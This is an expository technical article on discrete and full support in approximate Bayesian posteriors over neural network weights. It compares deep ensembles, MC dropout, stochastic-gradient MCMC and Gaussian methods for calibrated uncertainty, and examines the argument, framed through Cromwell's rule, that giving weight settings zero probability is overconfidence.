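# Discrete and full support in approximate posteriors over neural network weights, and what they mean for calibrated uncertainty

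## Weight posteriors, epistemic uncertainty and calibration

To estimate how uncertain a neural network's prediction is, researchers often average the outputs of several versions of the network, each with different weights (the numbers adjusted during training). The popular ways to get these versions are deep ensembles (networks trained separately from different random starts), Monte Carlo dropout (one network run many times with random units switched off) and stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (weights collected along a noisy training run). All three assign all of the probability to a finite set of weight settings and exactly zero to every other setting. Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, called this "pathological overconfidence", but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still treat deep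 ensembles as the standard for rating other methods.

### From a prior to a prediction

A network with $d$ weights has a $d$-dimensional weight space, where each point $w$ is one complete setting of the weights. Ordinary training picks a single point, while a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all the points and updates it with data.

The update needs two ingredients. The prior $p(w)$ states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and the usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

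$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

A setting of the weights therefore has high posterior density if it fits the data well and was not too implausible under the prior. Usually many settings meet both conditions, and their predictions can differ on inputs that the training data did not cover.

To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, a Bayesian neural network averages over all of them, with each setting weighted by its posterior density. The result is the predictive distribution:

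$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. The first obstacle is the denominator of Bayes' rule, the evidence $p(D)$, which is itself an integral of likelihood times prior over all of weight space. Because the network is a nonlinear function of its weights, the evidence has no closed form, and approximating it on a grid of weight values is infeasible. Farquhar and colleagues worked with networks of about 15 million weights. Trying just two values for each weight would mean $2^{15{,}000{,}000}$ settings, each needing its own pass over the training data.

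There are two main ways around this. One is to sample. A Markov chain can wander through weight space and visit regions in proportion to their posterior density, and it needs only the product $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$, because $p(D)$ cancels whenever the sampler compares two settings. The predictive distribution then becomes a plain average over $K$ stored networks:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, w_k)$$

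Deep ensembles use the same average, but their members come from ordinary training rather than a sampler. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that ensembles validly approximate the posterior only in special cases.

The other way, variational inference, is to choose a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and adjust it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log[q(w)/p(w \mid D)]$ over weights drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It penalises $q$ heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, and much less for missing a region where the posterior has high probability.

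The KL divergence to the posterior contains the unknown $p(D)$, so researchers maximise a different quantity that does not:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right)$$

The first term is the expected log-likelihood, which is higher when $q$ favors weights that fit the data. The second penalizes $q$ for differing from the prior. Maximizing $\mathcal{L}$ brings $q$ closer to the posterior because $\log p(D) = \mathcal{L}(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D))$. The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so any increase in $\mathcal{L}$ lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Since a KL divergence is never negative, $\mathcal{L}$ cannot exceed $\log p(D)$, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. In the most common version, mean-field variational inference, $q$ gives each weight an independent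 Gaussian with an adjustable mean and width, which doubles the number of parameters to learn.

Both routes give approximations, and Bayesian theory is not much help in ranking them. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that the classic case for Bayesian reasoning as the only rational kind applies only to exact inference, so every approximation fails equally by that standard. Farquhar proposes judging an approximate posterior by how useful it is on concrete decision problems. This is in some tension with the 2019 criticism, which rested partly on what is implausible in principle. It also means that the argument about zero probability needs support from measurements of how good a method's uncertainty estimates are.

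### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, a blurred scan may be compatible with two diagnoses, and more training scans would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which weights are right, and more training data could remove it.

The usual way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For class probabilities $p_c$ the entropy is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and two equally likely classes give the two-class maximum of 0.693 nats. Write $p_k$ for the class probabilities from network $k$ and $\bar{p}$ for their average. Then

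$$\underbrace{H[\bar{p}]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H[p_k]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much an observer would learn, on average, about which network is right by seeing the label. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) notes that the identity follows directly from the chain rule of entropy.

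Take two equally weighted networks, one of which gives a class probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total is 0.693 nats. Each network taken alone is fairly sure of its answer, with an entropy of 0.325 nats. The remaining 0.368 nats is epistemic, and it exists only because the networks disagree. Other pairs with the same average split quite differently:

| Predictions of the two networks | Total | Mean member entropy | Epistemic part |
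|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The averaged prediction alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. For a single network, the epistemic part is always zero, however little data it was trained on, because there is no other network whose predictions could differ from its own.

The middle row illustrates a complaint that Gillis and Trappenberg relay from earlier work, that mutual information stays low when members give distinct but individually vague predictions. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) instead uses the variance of the predicted probability across networks, which is 0.16 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second. The ratio is similar, so the choice of measure hardly matters for pairs like these.

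Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. The uncertainty that more data would actually remove is the entropy of the current prediction minus its entropy after unlimited further data. Mutual information only estimates this difference, using the model's own predictions of what the further data would look like. They found that the estimate could be far off when there was little data, even for very simple models that allow exact Bayesian inference. They also point out that different weights can give identical predictions, so a wide spread over weights doesn't necessarily mean that more data would remove much predictive uncertainty.

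An approximate posterior $q$ adds another source of error, because the formula then measures disagreement only among the networks that $q$ contains. If $q$ leaves out plausible networks that would have disagreed with the rest, the epistemic part can be too small. This is the most direct way that missing weight settings could cause overconfidence.

### Scoring the uncertainty

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right: of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ test predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

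$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Fifteen equal bins is a typical choice, and the result depends somewhat on the binning.

A model can have a low ECE without using any information about the individual input. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model which always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. In the main dataset of eye scans that Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) assembled in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, 19.6% of the training images and 19.2% of the test images show sight-threatening disease. A program that declared every eye healthy with 80.4% confidence would be right on 80.8% of the test images, for an ECE of 0.004,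 but it would miss every patient who needed treatment.

A good negative log-likelihood (NLL) is harder to achieve. NLL is the average of $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to the correct class. A correct class given probability 0.9 adds 0.105 nats to the sum being averaged, while one given only 0.001 adds 6.9, so NLL penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The program that calls every eye healthy would score about 0.49 nats, while a perfect one would score zero. Ovadia and colleagues note that NLL can overemphasize very small probabilities.

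Other tests measure whether the uncertainty is useful for decisions. In selective prediction, the cases with the most uncertain predictions are referred elsewhere. Band and colleagues refer the most uncertain fraction $\tau$ of the images to a medical expert and score the model on the remaining $1-\tau$. If uncertainty is higher on images the model is likely to get wrong, the score on the retained images rises with $\tau$. Computing the score at every referral rate gives a curve, which is often summarized by the area under it.

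Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether uncertainty is higher on inputs unlike the training data. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

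A method that does well at one of these tasks does not necessarily do well at the other. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran both tasks with the same type of network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single ordinary network was highly competitive in selective prediction, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at separating ImageNet photographs from obviously different images.

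### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Calibration on familiar data and sensible behaviour on unfamiliar data are separate properties. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, estimate the probability of a class after seeing it $s$ times in $N$ observations. The Bayesian estimate is $(s+\alpha)/(N+2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the prior's pull towards one half. Only $\alpha = 0$ makes the estimate unbiased, which is how they define perfect calibration. But with $\alpha = 0$, a single observation of the class gives a probability of 1 and an uncertainty of zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the same observation gives a probability of two thirds. If the class appears 9,000 times in 10,000 observations, the two estimates differ by less than 0.0001, so testing only where data are plentiful would not reveal that $\alpha = 0$ is overconfident after few observations.

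Trained networks can have good calibration scores and still be extremely confident where they have no evidence. Grefsrud and colleagues generated two-dimensional points from two classes with known distributions, so they could compare every prediction with the true probability. A deep ensemble and MC dropout were both reasonably well calibrated where most of the data lay, within about 20 or 30 of the centre, depending on the dataset. At distances of 80 and more, they generally gave one class a probability near 1, and predictions varied almost not at all between networks. A Gaussian process, a classical Bayesian method that does not use a neural network, gave probabilities of about 0.5 there, with high uncertainty. These are toy problems, and changing the networks' activation function sometimes raised the uncertainty far from the data, though not reliably.

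A method can also be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse calibrated on familiar ones. *VOLTA* (2026) compares uncertainty methods on image classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then shown pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. It reports an AUROC of 0.842 for MC dropout against 0.802 for its own method, but considerably worse calibration for MC dropout on the CIFAR-10 classes.

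Recalibrating a network on familiar data also doesn't keep it calibrated on unfamiliar data. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a single number, tuned on held-out data, to match its confidence to its accuracy. When Ovadia and colleagues corrupted the test images, for example by blurring them, the expected calibration error (ECE) of temperature-scaled networks rose significantly as the corruption grew, and ensembles and dropout tended to do better. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) even found that uncalibrated estimates captured the true uncertainty on out-of-distribution (OOD) data better than estimates recalibrated on familiar data.

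## What discrete support and full support mean for each method

Farquhar and colleagues based their claim of overconfidence on where an approximate posterior $q$ puts its probability in weight space. A few definitions make this claim precise and show that it applies to deep ensembles, MC dropout and stochastic-gradient MCMC for different reasons.

### Definitions

Write $B_r(w)$ for the ball of radius $r$ around a setting $w$, meaning all settings within distance $r$ of it. The support of $q$ is the set

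$$\mathrm{supp}(q) = \{\,w : q(B_r(w)) > 0 \text{ for every } r > 0\,\}$$

A setting belongs to the support if every ball around it, however small, has positive probability. The support is also the smallest closed set with probability one.

An atom is a single setting with positive probability of its own. A distribution has discrete support if all of its probability sits on atoms, here finitely many:

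$$q = \sum_{k} \pi_k\,\delta_{w_k}, \qquad \sum_k \pi_k = 1$$

The symbol $\delta_{w_k}$ stands for a point mass, which puts probability one on $w_k$. The average of any function over this point mass is the function's value at $w_k$.

A distribution has full support if every ball in weight space has positive probability. An intermediate case is low-dimensional support, where the distribution has no atoms but all of its probability lies on a set of zero volume, such as a line in a plane.

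In a network with one weight, the true posterior might be a smooth curve over that weight's possible values. A discrete approximation might put probability one third on each of −1, 0.5 and 2. It would then give the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 probability zero, even if the true posterior density is high there. A Gaussian approximation has positive density everywhere, and a standard Gaussian gives the same interval a probability of 0.048. Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2020) draw a similar contrast in *Beyond Discrete Support in Large-scale Bayesian Deep Learning*, a blog post about their paper.

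We need a second weight to picture low-dimensional support. The posterior is now a hill over a plane, and the approximation is a ridge of zero thickness along one line. That line contains infinitely many different networks, but a point chosen at random from the plane has probability zero of landing on it.

Even a Gaussian posterior gives each individual setting of the weights probability zero, because only regions have positive probability. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) fitted a ten-weight model to data generated from known weights. Their MC dropout posterior had 1,024 atoms, none of them at the true weights. They concluded that MC dropout gives the true model zero probability and that a Gaussian does not. But their figure for the mean-field Gaussian, a logarithm of 15.5, corresponds to more than five million, which is a density (probability per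 unit of volume). The Gaussian also gives the exact true weights probability zero. It differs from MC dropout in that it gives some probability to every ball around the true weights, however small, while MC dropout gives none to a ball small enough to miss all 1,024 atoms.

The definitions apply to idealised distributions over real-valued weights. On a computer, every distribution is discrete, since a 32-bit number has at most $2^{32}$ possible values.

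### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble has $K$ members, with final weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced the method as an alternative to Bayesian approaches for estimating uncertainty.

The procedure never refers to a posterior, but it is easy to say which approximate posterior would give the same predictions. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, write it as an average of point masses:

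$$q = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_{w_k}$$

If this $q$ replaces the posterior in the predictive integral, the integral becomes the plain average of the $K$ predictions, which is what the ensemble returns.

Hoffmann and Elster also explain that each atom sits at a local maximum of the posterior density if its network was trained to full convergence with weight decay. Weight decay, which ordinary training often includes, is a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights. With it, the training loss equals, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the likelihood times a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$. Hoffmann and Elster call the approximation crude because the ensemble gives the positions of $K$ such peaks but not their widths. Every atom also gets probability $1/K$, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds its peak.

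### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout started as a way to prevent overfitting. During training, each unit in the chosen layers outputs zero with probability $p$, and the units to drop are redrawn for every example. At test time, an ordinary dropout network uses all its units, with a correction for scale. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed MC dropout, which also drops units at random at test time. A network already trained with dropout needs no changes to use it.

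Switching off units may not look like a distribution over weights, but it is one. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, gives the algebra. Let $h$ be the row of outputs from one layer, $M$ the matrix of weights that leads to the next layer, and $z$ a row of random zeros and ones. Then

$$(h \odot z)\,M = h\,(\mathrm{diag}(z)\,M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element and $\mathrm{diag}(z)$ is the matrix with $z$ on its diagonal. On the left, some units output zero. On the right, every unit stays on and the matching rows of $M$ become zero. The two give the same result, so a random choice of units is also a random choice of weights. Row $i$ is either zero or its learned value $\theta_i$, and Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, write this as

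$$q(w_i) = p\,\delta_0 + (1-p)\,\delta_{\theta_i}$$

(In Gal and Ghahramani's own formulas $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, so the two terms swap.)

The switches are independent, so a network with $H$ droppable units has up to $2^H$ atoms. With two units and $p = 0.1$ there are four: both rows present (probability 0.81), only the first missing (0.09), only the second missing (0.09), and both missing (0.01). With 1,000 units there are up to about $10^{301}$ atoms, far more than any ensemble could have.

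However, training can't move the atoms independently because, as Le Folgoc and colleagues point out, a single learned setting $\theta$ determines all of them. One atom is at $\theta$, and the others are copies of $\theta$ with some coordinates set to zero. The atoms' probabilities depend on $p$, which the user typically chooses by hand. The biases (constants that a network adds to its units' inputs) normally have no switches, so each has just one value. The same pattern of atoms appears whatever the shape of the true posterior, even if it has a single peak. Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore regard the many separate peaks of MC dropout as an artefact of its design.

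### Stochastic-gradient MCMC

An ensemble needs a separate training run for each atom. Stochastic-gradient MCMC instead collects its networks along one long run, and adds noise so that the run explores the posterior. The simplest version is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, from Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. Suppose there are $N$ training examples and each step uses a random mini-batch $S$ of $n$ of them. The update is

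$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\left(\nabla \log p(w_t) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w_t)\right) + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon_t I)$$

The expression in brackets estimates the gradient of the log posterior. Its first term comes from the prior and its second from the data, scaled by $N/n$ to account for the examples outside the mini-batch. The noise $\xi_t$ keeps pushing the weights away from peaks of the posterior. Without it, this would be ordinary stochastic gradient training with step size $\epsilon_t/2$, and the weights would settle near a peak.

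The added noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\epsilon_t}$, while the gradient step is proportional to $\epsilon_t$. At $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the gradient has a coefficient of only 0.00005. The random error from using a mini-batch shrinks with the gradient step, so at small step sizes it is much smaller than the added noise. Welling and Teh show that as the step size falls towards zero, the weights converge to samples from the true posterior.

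Because each step adds Gaussian noise to every weight, the distribution of $w_{t+1}$ has full support after a single step. In the ideal case, the chain approaches the posterior itself, which also has full support if the prior is Gaussian and the classifier never outputs a probability of exactly zero. However, the user stores only $K$ weight settings, ideally far enough apart in the run to be nearly uncorrelated. The predictions therefore average over $K$ point masses, using the same formula as a deep ensemble.

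### The sampling distribution and the stored networks

Stochastic-gradient MCMC has discrete support only because we stop after saving $K$ networks. Deep ensembles are similar, because each member's starting weights come from a continuous distribution, usually Gaussian or uniform, and training transforms them into final weights that generally have a continuous distribution too.

A toy case can be worked out exactly. Take a network with one weight, a loss of $(w-1)^2/2$, a start drawn from a standard Gaussian, and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards 1, so after $t$ steps

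$$w_t = 1 + 0.9^t\,(w_0 - 1)$$

This is a Gaussian with standard deviation $0.9^t$, which is about 0.35 after ten steps and 0.00003 after a hundred. It has full support at every step and becomes a single atom only in the limit of infinite training. Real networks have many minima and flat directions, so their limit is more complicated. But even in this simple example, the width depends on how long training lasted and not on how much data there is, so a continuous sampling distribution isn't necessarily a good approximation to the posterior.

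Some theory treats the distribution as the main object and the ensemble members as samples from it. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) recasts training as optimisation over probability distributions instead of single weight settings. This puts deep ensembles and variational inference in one framework, which the paper uses to derive new kinds of ensembles whose members interact during training.

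MC dropout differs in that its sampling distribution is itself discrete. More passes can only produce the same $2^H$ settings, whereas more training runs for an ensemble, or more time for a Langevin chain, would keep producing new ones. Farquhar and colleagues object to both situations, so their criticism applies to the finite set of settings the user ends up with, whatever procedure produced it.

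A Gaussian posterior has full support, but any prediction made with it also uses a finite set of networks. In their tests on retinal images, Farquhar and colleagues averaged 16 samples from their full-support posterior, so the prediction for each image came from 16 weight settings, just as it would with a 16-member ensemble. In both cases, using a finite sample introduces its own error.

The difference is in what remains available afterwards. From the means $\mu$ and widths $\sigma$ of a mean-field Gaussian, a user can draw a new network as

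$$w = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

which costs one random number per weight. With ensembles and stochastic-gradient MCMC, as Farquhar and colleagues note in the blog post, getting another network requires the original training data. A new ensemble member takes a whole training run. In the retinal-image experiments a single pass through the training data took 5.6 minutes per member, and training takes many passes. This matters if the data are no longer available, for example for privacy reasons, or if a user wants extra samples for a difficult case. But cheap new samples don't require full support. MC dropout has them as well, since a new sample needs only a new set of random switches.

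### Continuous distributions with zero volume

Several methods have no atoms at all and still give zero probability to almost all of weight space. Gaussian dropout is a close relative of MC dropout. It multiplies each unit's output by a random number $s_i \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \alpha)$, where ordinary dropout would multiply by zero or one. The algebra above then gives

$$w_i = s_i\,\theta_i$$

so every possible value of row $i$ lies on the line through zero and $\theta_i$. If a weight matrix has 1,000 rows of 1,000 weights, 1,000 random numbers determine a million weights. This $q$ contains infinitely many different networks, but they occupy only a 1,000-dimensional slice of a million-dimensional space. Hron and colleagues show that such a $q$ leaves the usual variational objective undefined, just as atoms do.

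The name "Gaussian dropout" also refers to a version in which every weight gets its own independent noise. That version has full support, provided that no learned weight is exactly zero. The noise distribution can be the same in both versions, so the difference in support comes from whether weights share noise.

Other methods restrict the randomness to save memory or computation:

- Last-layer methods fix all the weights except those in the final layer, which get a Gaussian.
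- Subspace methods write $w = w_0 + Pz$, where $P$ is a fixed matrix and $z$ is a short random vector, so that $w$ can move in only a few directions.
- Rank-1 methods multiply the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by $r_i s_j$, where $r$ and $s$ are random vectors. For the matrix of a million weights this takes 2,000 random numbers.

Hoffmann and Elster combine a last-layer method with a deep ensemble. They train the members as usual, then compute the width of a Gaussian to replace each point mass. The Gaussian could in principle cover all the weights, which would give full support, but they make only the last layer random because the best width then has an explicit formula. The support is therefore $K$ separate flat sheets in weight space, one for each member. The mean prediction stays approximately the same, and the epistemic variance gains a term for the uncertainty around each member,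 which a plain ensemble leaves out. A method can thus add some of the uncertainty that an ensemble misses even when its support is far from full.

How much a low-dimensional approximation loses depends on which directions it keeps. Hron and colleagues used an objective designed for such cases to find the best approximation of a full-support Gaussian by one that lies in a lower-dimensional plane. The best plane follows the directions in which the original varies most, as in principal component analysis. If a posterior had variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 in three directions, the best line would preserve 99% of the total variance but give zero probability to everything off the line. Preserving most of the variance doesn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates. A weight direction can have high posterior variance because the network's output barely depends on it, and keeping that direction then adds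 little to the disagreement between predictions.

### Support and width

Full support also doesn't determine how wide a distribution is. The three spikes at −1, 0.5 and 2 have a variance of 1.5. A Gaussian with a variance of $10^{-6}$ has full support, but the chance that a weight lands more than 0.01 from its mean is about $10^{-23}$, so for most purposes it is equivalent to a single network. Some researchers start mean-field training from this variance and stop before the widths have grown much. Farquhar and colleagues write that this amounts to "approximating a deterministic network", although the distribution satisfies their requirement of full support.

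The atoms of a discrete posterior can be far apart. Under MC dropout, a weight with learned value $\theta$ has variance $p(1-p)\theta^2$, so with $p = 0.5$ and $\theta = 2$ the variance is 1. Gal and Ghahramani note in their appendix that the mixture has nonzero variance even though each point mass has zero variance.

In the same appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace the two point masses in the dropout posterior with two very narrow Gaussians to keep the KL divergence from the prior finite. They suggest a standard deviation as small as $10^{-33}$, which a computer would in effect round to zero. Their version of MC dropout therefore formally has full support, but in practice it makes the same predictions as the version with point masses. Because the type of support can change without changing the predictions, it can't by itself determine how confident they are.

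The table below compares the methods for a network with $d$ weights, $m$ of them in the last layer, and $H$ droppable units. The radial posterior is the full-support alternative that Farquhar and colleagues proposed. The table leaves out the compute used for prediction because every method needs $K$ passes through a network to average $K$ predictions.

| Method | Support | Numbers stored | What a new sample takes |
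|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Discrete, $K$ atoms | $Kd$ | A full training run, with the data |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | Discrete, $K$ atoms | $Kd$ | More steps of the chain, with the data |
| MC dropout | Discrete, up to $2^H$ atoms | About $d$ | $H$ random switches |
| Gaussian dropout, noise shared by row | Low-dimensional | About $d$ | $H$ random numbers |
| Hoffmann and Elster's last-layer ensemble | Low-dimensional, $K$ sheets | $K(d+1)$ | A random choice of member and $m$ random numbers |
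| Mean-field Gaussian | Full | $2d$ | $d$ random numbers |
| Radial posterior | Full | $2d$ | $d$ random numbers and one more per layer |

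## The argument that zero probability in weight space is overconfidence

Farquhar and colleagues state their case against discrete support in a few sentences. Written out in full, it has three premises:

1. An approximate posterior $q$ expresses degrees of belief about which weights are right.
2. A discrete $q$ gives probability zero to all of weight space except a finite set of atoms.
3. Nothing in the prior or the data justifies ruling out all those other weights.

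If these are all true, $q$ expresses more certainty about the weights than the evidence supports, and in that sense it is overconfident.

By definition, a discrete $q$ gives zero probability to almost every setting of the weights. There is also a strong case that the evidence does not justify this. With a Gaussian prior, the exact posterior normally has full support, so even very bad settings keep some density. For example, a setting that gives each of 1,000 training labels probability 0.01, where a good setting gives 0.9, has a likelihood that is lower by a factor of about $10^{1954}$ but still not zero. A discrete $q$ even excludes settings that fit well. Changing one weight of an ensemble member by a millionth usually makes no noticeable difference to the fit, yet the ensemble gives the original setting probability $1/K$ and gives zero probability to the altered setting and a small region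 around it.

The posterior and $q$ contradict each other completely. A finite set of points has no volume, so the posterior gives the $K$ atoms a combined probability of zero, while $q$ gives them a combined probability of one.

The premise about belief is easier to doubt. Farquhar concedes in the 2022 thesis that nobody knows what the usual priors over network weights mean, let alone whether they match anyone's beliefs. It is also unclear what the "right" weights would be, because swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, gives a different point in weight space but the same function. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ such arrangements, and no data could favour one over another.

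### Cromwell's rule

The argument rests on a general principle from Lindley's *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980). A hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood. Lindley thought this unreasonably rigid and proposed that no possibility should get probability zero unless logic settles the matter, as it does for the millionth digit of π. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong.

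Lindley gives two versions of the rule for continuous quantities. The first is that the density should never be zero, and the second is that no open set should have probability zero. The second is the same condition as full support, so every discrete $q$ violates it and every Gaussian with positive widths satisfies it.

Lindley offered the rule as an extra axiom because the ordinary laws of probability allow zeros. In the paper's example, someone is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones comes from the equivalent of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, this person still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one, which is coherent but a bad way to learn. Someone who started with a uniform prior over the chance of a one would by then put that chance at 1/102. But if the digits alternated, this second person would never learn it, because a model with a constant chance gives zero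 probability to any dependence between neighbouring digits. A richer model can include such dependence, but it will leave out other possibilities.

A Gaussian over the weights of one neural network architecture also gives probability zero to every function that the architecture cannot compute. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) makes this point with the example of a linear model, which can't represent a quadratic and only becomes more certain of a wrong answer with more data. So full support over the weights satisfies Cromwell's rule only within the chosen architecture, and the choice of that architecture itself breaks the rule.

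Lindley accepts that people need simplifications, and he allows a working model that gives some possibilities zero density if its user is prepared to abandon it when the data look surprising. A deep ensemble could count as such a model if its user is willing to retrain it. The rule applies most strongly when someone intends to keep $q$ and update it, because new data can't then raise the probability of a weight setting that starts at zero.

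### From weights to predictions

Overconfidence about weights differs from overconfidence in predictions. Farquhar and colleagues measured calibration on retinal images and found that MC dropout and deep ensembles made overconfident predictions. They did not infer this from the zero probabilities in weight space.

The argument would also need the premise that the weights missing from $q$ would, on balance, have made the predictions less confident. This may often be true, but it doesn't follow from discreteness. For example, leaving out a network that differs from an atom only in the order of its hidden units doesn't change the predictions.

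The premise is most plausible for a single atom. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, argues that ordinary training produces overconfident networks because it keeps only one setting of the weights, when a finite dataset leaves other explanations open. But Wilson regards a deep ensemble as a promising step towards fixing this, even though it only replaces one atom with several. On this view, overconfidence comes from neglecting explanations that make different predictions, and a few well-placed atoms can cover some of them.

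### The probability of the true model

Every continuous distribution, including the exact posterior, gives the true model probability zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues make the related criticism that MC dropout does this, but if it were a fault, exact Bayesian inference would have it too.

The charge of overconfidence is stronger when applied to neighbourhoods. In the ten-weight test, MC dropout gives a ball of radius 0.01 around the true weights zero probability unless one of its 1,024 atoms falls inside. A Gaussian gives the ball a probability of roughly the density there times the ball's volume, which is only $2.55 \times 10^{-20}$ in ten dimensions. The mean-field Gaussian has a density of about 5.5 million, so it gives the ball a probability of $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$, or one in seven trillion. The Gaussian closest to the exact posterior gives about $9 \times 10^{-14}$, so the mean-field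 fit is not why the probability is so small.

The difference between zero and one in seven trillion can matter if $q$ is updated on later data, because an update can make a tiny probability large but leaves zero at zero. When predictions are averaged over $q$, a region with so little probability contributes essentially nothing by itself, although a great many such regions together can matter.

Le Folgoc and colleagues also report the KL divergence from the exact posterior to each approximation, which was between 0.8 and 4.2 nats for the Gaussians and infinite for MC dropout. It would be infinite for any discrete $q$, even one made of a billion draws from the exact posterior, so the infinite value doesn't show how well MC dropout's atoms are placed.

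### Why the KL divergence breaks down

Variational inference uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from $q$ to the posterior, which is also undefined when $q$ has atoms and the posterior does not. Hron and colleagues explain that $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ exists only if $q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $p$, meaning that $q$ gives probability zero to every set that has probability zero under $p$. Under dropout, row $i$ of a weight matrix is always either zero or its learned value $\theta_i$. A Gaussian prior and the resulting posterior both give this pair of points probability zero, but $q$ gives it probability one.

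The evidence lower bound contains the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior, so it is undefined as well. This is a problem for MC dropout, whose Bayesian interpretation rests on the claim that dropout training maximises the bound. Setting the divergence to infinity, as many textbooks do in such cases, doesn't help because the bound would then be negative infinity for every choice of $\theta$.

A one-weight example shows where the infinity comes from. Replace an atom at $\theta$ with a Gaussian of standard deviation $\tau$, and let the prior be a standard Gaussian. Then

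$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{N}(\theta, \tau^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\right) = -\ln \tau + \frac{\tau^2 + \theta^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

As $\tau$ shrinks, the Gaussian approaches the atom and the divergence grows without limit:

| $\tau$ | KL in nats, $\theta = 1$ | KL in nats, $\theta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| $10^{-33}$ | 76.0 | 77.5 |

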